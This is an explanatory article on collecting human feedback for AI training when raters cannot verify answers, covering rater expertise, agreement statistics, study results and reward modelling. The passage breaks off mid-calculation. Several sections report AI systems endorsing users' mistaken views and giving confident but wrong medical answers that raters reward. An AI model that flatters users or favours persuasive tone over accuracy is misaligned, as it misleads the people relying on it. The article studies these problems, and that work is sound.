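# Designing human feedback for subjects where raters cannot check the answer

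## What is a rater doing when there is no answer key?

In machine learning, human feedback means the judgements that people, called raters, annotators or labellers, give on an AI system's outputs so that its developers can train or test it. Some raters are paid contractors, some are volunteers, and some are specialists with demonstrated knowledge of the subject. A rater reads a question and one or more answers and records a label. This works well enough when the rater can tell whether an answer is good, as with a limerick or a summary of a short article. But in medicine, law or advanced mathematics, a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one.

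Suppose a rater with no medical training is comparing two answers to a patient's question: "I take simvastatin for cholesterol and my doctor has prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection. Can I take both?" Answer A says no, explains that the antibiotic raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, and tells the patient to speak to the prescriber first. Answer B says yes, people often take antibiotics alongside a statin, and adds friendly advice about finishing the course and drinking plenty of water.

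Answer A is right. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, in *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, says patients should not take clarithromycin with simvastatin. New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2014), warns that the combination can cause life-threatening muscle breakdown. B's reassurance would be sound for patients on rosuvastatin or fluvastatin, who can keep taking their statin during a course of clarithromycin under the same NHS guidance. A rater can't tell from the wording which answer is right, so they have to know the drug or look it up.

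Models do make mistakes of this sort. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case in which an AI found "no major interactions" between ibuprofen and SSRIs, a class of antidepressants. The NHS's *What sertraline is for* names ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with sertraline, an SSRI. People also miss such errors. In a small fact-check for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained an error, usually a plausible one, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who did catch a model inventing things was an expert on the topic, Italian comics.

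### From a label to a model

A developer can ask the rater for a correctness label, a judgement that an answer is right or wrong, or a preference label, a judgement that one of two answers is better. A rater who knows nothing about statins can't honestly give a correctness label here, but can choose B in seconds because it is warmer and easier to follow. The preference label doesn't record that reason.

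Raters can agree on which answer is better without noticing the same mistakes. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about drug therapy, one by a physician and one by ChatGPT. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, and their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Then they marked which answers contained factual errors, and agreement fell to 0.49. The beginner found errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

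Some studies are designed to allow for raters who cannot check the answer. Raters for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the medical expertise to judge it. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), general practitioners picked the better of two answers on each of six dimensions, including accuracy and relevance, so that they would not mistake a pleasant manner for accuracy.

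Preference labels matter because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well with a predictor of human judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the simplest version in four steps, and the drug question can go through them:

1. Raters compare answers. The untrained rater prefers B.
2. If several raters judged the same pair, an aggregation rule such as majority vote turns their labels into one.
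3. Developers train a reward model on these labels. It learns to score answers so that, in most pairs, the one raters preferred gets the higher score.
4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model towards whatever scores higher.

Humans don't read most of the answers in step 4. This label pushes the reward model towards B, whatever the model learned about statins from its earlier training on text. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly, but the bad label still affects the training.

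Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also use labels. A model's score is usually the share of its answers that match an answer key or that graders accept. If the key came from raters who believed the answer was B, a model that correctly answers A loses a point.

Google's contractors are the best-documented case of unqualified people doing this work. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that raters without specific expertise were assessing answers on subjects that included medication doses, with deadlines as short as three minutes (reprinted by OSnews in *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*). For a time, contractors could skip questions outside their knowledge. In December 2024 Android Authority, following a TechCrunch investigation, described new instructions not to skip such prompts and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Raters also had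 to add a note that they lacked domain knowledge, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. Laboratories now hire specialists as well. PYMNTS, in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with laboratories to teach and grade models, though at those prices nobody sends every item to a specialist.

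### Why the key is missing

Ground truth is the correct answer to an item, established independently of the rater who labels it. People say "there is no ground truth" about quite different situations.

In the drug question, ground truth exists and any pharmacist could supply it. This rater just doesn't have it.

Sometimes the answer exists but costs a lot to find. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) paid medical experts $130 an hour to judge passages from chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. On first reading, the experts said in 12% of their judgements that they would need to do more research, compared with 35% for fact-checkers hired to judge the same passages. Asking a more qualified person helps here, but that person then has to work out the answer.

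Sometimes competent people who have all the facts still don't agree on an answer. They may differ on whether a reply should sound brisk or warm, and specialists disagree on some clinical questions. Benchmark makers tend to drop such items. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) removed three questions from its medical test because at least two experts had marked them as ambiguous, which left 105. This is a reasonable way to clean a test, but the score then covers only questions that have an answer key.

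The usual advice for checking labels depends on whether the feature is objective. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends direct measurement or a single careful annotator for objective features, and several raters for subjective ones. The drug question is objective, but care alone won't answer it, which is why the same guide adds that specialised topics often need domain experts. Labels alone don't show which situation produced them, since a two-to-one split among raters looks the same whether one of them knew the pharmacology, nobody had time to check, or the question was a matter of taste.

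### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that whether developers who know that B is dangerous may overrule the rater depends on the rater's role. He distinguishes three roles that developers seldom spell out.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels.

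Under the evidence model, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence of either kind.

When raters act as an authority, their votes count because they belong to a randomly chosen, representative group, which Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature". The group's decision gives developers a reason to act even when they think it is mistaken.

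Of the roles a rater can play, only giving evidence about facts depends directly on knowledge of the subject. For that role, Coyne would give priority to raters with expertise and perhaps exclude the rest. An untrained rater can still give good evidence about what ordinary people find rude, and the authority model calls for ordinary members of the public. But a representative vote cannot make clarithromycin safe to take with simvastatin. Extension, in which the rater copies the designers, can depend on expertise indirectly. Coyne points out that the designers may themselves prefer to track some independent standard, and then they should choose raters who can track it. If they want true answers about drugs, they need raters who know about drugs.

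Coyne assigns medication dosage to the evidence model because designers are no better placed than annotators to know the correct dose. This is persuasive if the annotators are pharmacists. If they are untrained, neither they nor the designers have an advantage, and their labels are weak evidence.

Raters rarely learn which role they have. Under the InstructGPT instructions, they had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. He proposes splitting the task into a separate pipeline for each quality, so that pharmacists might judge accuracy while other people judge tone. He concedes that this takes more computing and that someone must still decide how much each quality counts. Google's instruction to rate the parts one understands also splits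 the task to some extent, but only if the developer does not treat a rating of the prose as a judgement of the pharmacology.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy, the share of a rater's labels that match ground truth, can make a careless rater look good when most answers are right. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. A rater with those rates who reviewed 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, would catch 44 errors and flag 90 correct answers, for an accuracy of 85.4%. A rater who marked everything correct without reading it would score 90%. So it is better to report the catch rate, or recall, and the false positive rate, which here is the share of correct answers that the rater marks as wrong.

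All of these need ground truth. Without it, researchers usually fall back on inter-rater agreement, which asks how often raters give the same label. Raw agreement has the same flaw as accuracy, because two people who nearly always say "correct" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two raters and 100 answers:

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
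| **Rater 1: correct** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater 1: wrong** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "correct" 90% of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

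κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic behind the 0.94 and 0.49 above, follows a similar logic and can be used with more than two raters and with missing labels. For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

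None of these statistics uses the correct answers. To return to simvastatin, two raters might judge twenty answers about taking it with clarithromycin. Ten answers say the combination is fine and ten warn against it. Both raters believe the combination is harmless.

| Answers | Ground truth | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reassurances | wrong | correct | correct |
| 10 warnings | correct | wrong | wrong |

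Observed agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 1, even though accuracy is zero. The raters' errors are correlated, meaning they make mistakes together on the same items. A third rater with the same belief would only make the result look more reliable.

Cecil and Freedman found a milder version of this problem with real raters. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers labelled 1,741 sections of chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 85%, but alpha was only 0.15. The raters were unanimous on 77% of the sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. When GPT-5 looked for errors, only 2% of its flags were correct according to the unanimous human labels. After medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, the figure for the same flags rose to 90%. By that revised standard, an individual rater had caught about 21% of the errors.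 Recall was low in all three groups, so missing knowledge was not the only problem. The 90% figure somewhat overstates GPT-5's accuracy, because the experts saw its comments and reviewed mainly the sections that it or a rater had flagged. In new runs whose flags nobody reviewed, the figure was about 82%. The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another.

A high kappa can still be informative if we know what information the raters had. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), an AI judge and one non-expert author labelled 200 answers to questions about medical images and reached a kappa of 0.93. The judge had the reference answer to compare against, so the result is good evidence that it recognises a match much as a person does. No clinician reviewed the labels, so we can infer little about whether the medical content was correct.

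To learn how often raters are wrong, someone has to get the correct answers another way. In citizen science, volunteers help gather or classify research data. They label enormous numbers of photographs of plants and animals, often without the training to be sure of a species, and specialists can later check a random sample and count the mistakes. A pharmacist could do the same for a sample of answers about drugs. This method doesn't work for questions on which competent people have no agreed answer, because the specialist has no standard for identifying mistakes.

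## How much worse are the judgements of people who do not know the subject?

Researchers can measure how much a lack of subject knowledge affects accuracy by giving the same questions to specialists and to capable people from other fields. Rein and colleagues (2023) did this for *GPQA*, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

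This is close to a worst case, because the question writers wanted questions that a determined outsider with a search engine would still get wrong. People don't design ordinary questions about health or tax that way. The specialists also made mistakes, and their score rises to 74% if we leave out the clear ones that they recognised afterwards.

### Answering a question and judging an answer

GPQA's participants had to find an answer, whereas a rater already has one to look at. The tasks differ partly because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer options. Suppose people either know an answer or guess. Someone who knows a share k of the answers scores k + (1 − k)/4 on a four-option test, so the outsiders' score of 34% implies that they know 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% implies 53%. If the same people chose between one right and one wrong answer, as raters often do when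 they give preference labels, they would score k + (1 − k)/2, or 56% and 77%. The outsiders' score would rise by 22 points with no change in what they know. These figures are only a rough guide, because real people have partial knowledge and a well-made wrong option attracts more than its share of guesses.

A finished answer can also make the work easier, because it contains names to look up and claims to compare with a source. A rater with the simvastatin question could search for the two drugs together and find the warning quickly.

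But a finished answer can also persuade people when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered hard questions after seeing a language model's answer. When the model gave no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident when the model was wrong, and spent about 53 seconds on the question, compared with 63 when it was right. If half of the model's answers had been wrong, people would have been right about 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

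The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, and they attributed the result to that choice. People judge badly when the wrong answer matches what most of them already believe, so the result doesn't show that people generally prefer wrong answers. "Antibiotics are fine with a statin" could easily be one of these common mistaken beliefs.

### The same answers in front of both groups

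People increasingly ask chatbots for emotional support, but a warm reply can confirm a mistaken reading of events. Suppose a user writes that her sister cancelled dinner because she doesn't respect her. A reply might comfort the user, suggest that the sister was tired, or agree that the sister doesn't respect her. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these behaviours Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, and divides each into three narrower behaviours that a rater can mark as present or absent.

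In one study, GPT-5.6 answered each of 30 Reddit posts three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. Then 94 American adults, recruited online, used a simplified version of the raters' coding scheme, with about three people coding each reply.

| | Agreement between the trained raters | Agreement between lay raters | Behaviours present that the lay majority caught | Behaviours absent that the lay majority left unmarked |
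|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soothe** | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| **Reframe** | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| **Endorse** | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

Agreement is measured by weighted kappa for the trained pair and by an intraclass correlation for the lay raters. The two measures are similar enough for a rough comparison. In the last two columns, a behaviour counts as present or absent only if both trained raters said so. The 60% for Endorse is 18 of 30 cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%).

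The lay raters had definitions in front of them and were looking for endorsement, yet a majority vote still missed two cases in five. These should have been the clearer cases, because both trained raters had to agree on them. But the trained raters' agreement with each other on Endorse was only 0.40, so the standard is not very reliable. Endorsement isn't always a fault either, since the sister may be disrespectful. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone's mood or relationships.

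The general helpfulness ratings may matter more for training. Across a larger set of about 9,000 replies, the friend version endorsed the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version. Yet lay raters scored their helpfulness almost the same on a scale from 0 to 4, with 2.87 for the friend version, 2.78 for the therapist version and 2.73 for the default. The difference between friend and therapist was small enough to pass an equivalence test specified in advance. A developer who collected only the helpfulness scores would not find out that the replies differed.

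An older study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found something similar with medical answers. The researchers had a language model answer 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high-accuracy if none said no and at most two said maybe. By this rule, 44% of the answers were low-accuracy.

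Three hundred people without medical training took part in experiments of 100 people each. In the first, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, people who did not know the source rated how valid, trustworthy and complete the answers were. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, and said they would follow the advice in those AI answers.

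An answer could count as low-accuracy here if four physicians said "maybe", which is a much milder judgement than four saying "no". The doctors' replies were also easy to outscore, because they were quick posts on a website, and one of the printed examples contains several typing errors. High-accuracy AI answers scored higher than the doctors' replies, so accuracy may have influenced the ratings somewhat. Still, people were willing to act on answers that physicians had doubts about, and a rater who would act on an answer would probably label it as good.

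In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used more recent models. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions from a medical forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT best on accuracy and lowest on potential harm. The lay raters gave all three similarly good marks. But the physicians scored accuracy, completeness and harm, while the lay raters scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from the different criteria rather than from the raters' expertise.

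Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians thought more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand, but among Gemini's, lay people had more trust in those that physicians thought more accurate. With 30 answers per model, I would not rely much on either result.

The same pattern appears in advice on technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner using someone's phone to track them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), specialists marked 22 chatbot answers as perfect. Participants' ratings of those answers did not differ significantly from their ratings of the others. They were most confident in the chatbot Aimee, which produced two of the perfect answers, while GPT produced ten. So few answers cannot rule out a modest difference.

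### When both groups choose between two texts

Unlike these studies, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) put the question that RLHF depends on, "which of these two is better?", to specialists and lay people judging literary prose. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and several AI models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

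In one condition, the AI worked only from a prompt with examples. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned it, meaning that they had trained it further, on the author's complete works. The published odds ratios correspond to roughly these shares of choices going to the AI passage:

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Better writing, prompted AI** | 27% | 57% |
| **Closer to the author's style, prompted AI** | 29% | 51% |
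| **Better writing, fine-tuned AI** | 58% | 70% |
| **Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI** | 74% | 80% |

General readers and MFA readers gave opposite verdicts on prompted AI writing. A developer would conclude from the general readers' labels that the model already wrote better than trained humans, but from the MFA readers' labels that it still wrote much worse. After fine-tuning, both groups leaned towards the AI writing, general readers more strongly.

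The MFA-trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the quality of prompted writing. Two general readers picked at random would agree barely more often than chance, yet as a group they favoured the AI. With enough labels, even a slight shared preference like this becomes a clear majority.

Literature has no answer key, so nobody can say that the general readers were wrong. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages, although they never judged their own, and they may have favoured the sort of writing their courses taught. But they did notice something real about the text, because they marked down passages that an AI detector also flagged, and cliché density accounted for part of that effect. The general readers hardly marked those passages down.

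Experts don't always prefer the version that has been through more testing. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), general participants and experts compared survey questions written by a language model with versions that had gone through a further round of AI pretesting. General participants were split, but experts preferred the earlier versions and found the later ones more biased.

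Expertise also comes in degrees. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five annotators with postgraduate degrees compare long AI-written reports on computer science questions and also score them on separate criteria. In one round, the questions were within or near the annotators' own fields. In another, each annotator wrote questions about a topic they knew intimately. An AI judge's overall scores agreed with the annotators' preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first round and 57.3% in the second.

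With 60 and 75 pairs, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the questions were not the same. The annotators' responses to disagreement are more informative. Hwang and colleagues showed them cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. Annotators insisted on their own answer about equally often in both rounds, in 15–17% of cases. But they switched to the AI's answer more often on questions near their field, and called the difference a matter of opinion more often on their own topics. Someone with a doctorate in computer science may therefore still be partly an outsider when judging a report on another specialist's topic within the field.

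### What people go by when they can't check

Raters who cannot check the pharmacology in two answers still have to choose between them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone affects raters' judgements. The researchers had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text and another marked its errors. The researchers also marked errors themselves, in 300 examples for each type of error, to estimate which errors the texts really contained.

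Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. They marked more factual errors in uncertain-sounding texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers were penalising the texts for sounding unsure. The uncertain texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

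Three researchers marked their own experiment, so the marking was not independent, and the models date from 2023. The subjects were not technical, and a crowdworker could have looked up most of the facts about a kettle or a news story. The effect therefore does not depend on the material being too difficult for crowdworkers.

Assertive texts also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raises ratings, because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

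One kind of error also affected how raters judged the rest of a text. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text written for a completely different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts independently of the request. If a bad impression lowers the mark for accuracy, a good impression probably raises it, so an answer with a friendly opening would have an advantage before the rater reached the drug names.

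Length is harder to separate from other features. A longer answer may contain more useful detail as well as more padding, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment tone and length changed together. In Shekar and colleagues' medical study, the doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer had similar word counts and readability scores, so length probably doesn't explain why people trusted the low-accuracy AI answers.

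Style affects lay raters differently depending on the subject, and they do not consistently prefer either plain or difficult writing. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advice was also harder to read, scoring 72 on a scale of complexity against 57 for the lawyers'. The researchers did not test whether the difficult language caused the preference, though it may have made the model's advice sound more lawyerly. For stories, *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of mostly lay readers who put most weight on readability and rich language. Hosking and colleagues found that complex wording made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

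Agreement with the user is another cue. A rater who doesn't know that a user's claim is false is likely to see a reply that agrees as correct and one that objects as wrong and rude. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this effect in three existing sets of preference labels. An AI grader scored each response on a scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. They counted how often the preferred response was the one that agreed more with the user, and subtracted how often it was the one that agreed less.

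| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | Crowdworkers imagining they had made the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| **Community Alignment** | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. Preferred responses are only slightly more agreeable on average, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the effect comes from cases in which the user was right. If the user had said something true about statins, a pharmacist would prefer the more agreeable response too.

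Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is still worrying, because users who make such claims often need someone to disagree. The analysis doesn't separate raters who knew that a claim was invalid from those who didn't, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from raters' lack of knowledge.

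### Ratings with no opinion behind them

A rater who relies on any of these cues has still formed some sort of judgement. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They call such answers non-attitudes. One sign of a non-attitude is that the same person answers quite differently when asked again.

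Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for that sign in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and some happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, a person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

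The researchers classed another 14 of the 44 cases as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Such an answer can look balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it differently each time. The researchers assigned these categories based on the content, and they had already selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. So the shares apply only to the inconsistent ratings, and we can't use them to estimate how many ratings in PRISM don't reflect an opinion.

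In PluriHarms, the other dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different technical words. Among pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Because these ratings lean towards calling things harmless, they may not cancel out across raters as random carelessness might.

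The choice of which raters to exclude can change nearly one label in five (18.6% here), but we can't conclude that the original majority was wrong on those labels. The remaining raters were more consistent, which doesn't mean they were more accurate. Someone who gives 100 to almost everything will look very consistent, because there is no room left on the scale to differ, and that could produce some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

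Repeating an item can show that a rater has no settled view, but it cannot detect a firmly held false belief. A rater who is sure that clarithromycin is harmless will give the same wrong label every time.

### Ignorance, haste and carelessness

An untrained rater might give a wrong label because they didn't know the answer, didn't have time to find it, or didn't try. Each cause needs a different remedy. An extra ten minutes won't help a rater who cannot understand what they find, and hiring an expert such as a pharmacist is needlessly expensive if a bonus for careful work would fix the problem.

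An experimenter could separate the effects of time, effort and knowledge by giving pharmacists and untrained people the same answers about drugs, allowing either two or twenty minutes per answer, and paying some of them extra for correct labels. If the untrained raters do better with twenty minutes, lack of time was part of the problem, and if they do better with the bonus, lack of effort was part of it. Any gap that remains between them and the pharmacists when both groups have twenty minutes and the bonus is probably due to knowledge. None of the studies above did all of this, but some rule out one explanation or another.

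GPQA gives the best evidence that missing knowledge causes errors. Its non-specialists spent over half an hour on a typical question and could search the web, so neither haste nor obvious carelessness is a good explanation for their 34% accuracy. Wen and colleagues' (2024) evaluators worked under a time limit and Google's contractors had three-minute deadlines, so the errors in those cases cannot come from missing knowledge alone. Fact-checkers in Cecil and Freedman's study said they needed to do more research about three times as often as medical experts did, so a deadline that suits an expert may be far too short for anyone else.

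Effort is the hardest of the three to observe. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers rated the text written for a different request lower over 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But people can see at a glance that a text is about the wrong subject, so this doesn't show that they would do the searching needed to check a fact. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistent ratings persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items. That makes simple inattention a less likely explanation, but passing those tests doesn't show that people check facts either.

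Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) offer less direct evidence in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three communication experts and a larger group of crowdworkers annotated 21 features of 200 conversations in which one person offered another support with a problem. The experts agreed well on visible features, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (median kappa 0.77), but much less on whether a response conveyed an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29).

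Crowdworkers' agreement with the experts had little relation to how hard the feature was, with a correlation of 0.17 across the features, so something besides difficulty was probably involved. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers on small tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines, which would be a problem of effort. They also suggest that lay people may not recognise skilled empathy because they seldom produce it themselves, which would be a problem of knowledge. Their data fit both explanations.

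Specialists also fail to check answers thoroughly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts assessed a system that answers scholarly questions with full citations. Only one of them set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others either did not check systematically or came across mistakes by accident. Their expertise could not help them judge citations they never opened. If a developer replaces a crowdworker with a doctor but leaves the task the same, some of the errors will remain.

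People may also put in less effort because they don't know the subject. The participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* spent less time on wrong answers than on right ones, presumably because the wrong ones seemed plausible. A pharmacist who saw simvastatin and clarithromycin in the same sentence would have a reason to slow down, because the two drugs interact.

### Where lay raters do well

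Lay raters do better when what they are judging is visible in the text. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, reports that combined labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or finding the names in a passage, but that specialists are often essential for legal text. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, agreement among crowdworkers was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The lay raters in the emotional-support study identified 86% of the soothing that both trained raters had marked, but they also marked it in many places where the trained raters had not.

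Lay people and specialists sometimes prefer the same answers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated answers from language models above answers from licensed therapists on every quality in the survey. A reader can judge these qualities, such as clarity, encouragement and respect, from the answer. Participants were less sure whether such answers would work as therapy, which the ratings could not measure.

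Lay raters can resist flattery. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the user had made an invalid moral claim, and preferred it by 7.7 points when the user had made an unsupported claim about themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain why this dataset differs from the other two. If they are right, a developer can change some of what lay raters reward without teaching them about the subject.

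An untrained rater can also notice when two answers contradict each other, as the two about simvastatin do. The rater can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing any pharmacology, but can't record this if the form only lets raters choose the better answer.

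## What does a model learn from raters who cannot check its answers?

A reward model turns raters' choices into scores, so what it learns about simvastatin depends on how often raters choose each answer. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

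P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic curve. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A is one point ahead it wins 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. Training works backwards, looking for the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices. For a single pair in which raters choose A with probability p, the fitted gap is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

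If raters choose A 90% of the time, the reward gap is 2.20. Neither formula includes ground truth, so the reward model learns whatever the raters' choices imply.

### Random mistakes

Suppose raters prefer the correct answer with probability p, but they record the opposite of what they meant with probability e, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. A recorded vote for the correct answer is either a real preference for it, with probability (1 − e)p, or a slip by someone who preferred the other, with probability e(1 − p). Together these make

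e + (1 − 2e)p

This is above one half whenever p is, as long as e is below one half. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the correct answer wins 74% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 but stays positive. At e = 0.5, each answer in a pair wins half the time, so the model can't learn anything from the comparisons.

A smaller gap takes more comparisons to detect, but developers can collect more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 preference labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The reward improved along the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though the curve fit the data slightly less closely. The theory also predicts this, but only with more comparisons.

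Reward models can also tolerate a lot of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training labels with arbitrary ones and tested the models on clean data. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels arbitrary, 76% with half, and 53% with all of them. An arbitrary choice between two answers is still right half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary is like setting e to about 0.25.

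If developers know e, they can undo its effect by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

### Mistakes that point the same way

Raters who cannot check a fact rarely choose at random, because they go by cues such as a confident tone. Suppose that 20% of raters can verify the answer about simvastatin and always choose correctly. The other 80% can't, and they pick the wrong answer 70% of the time because it sounds more confident. The correct answer then wins

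0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

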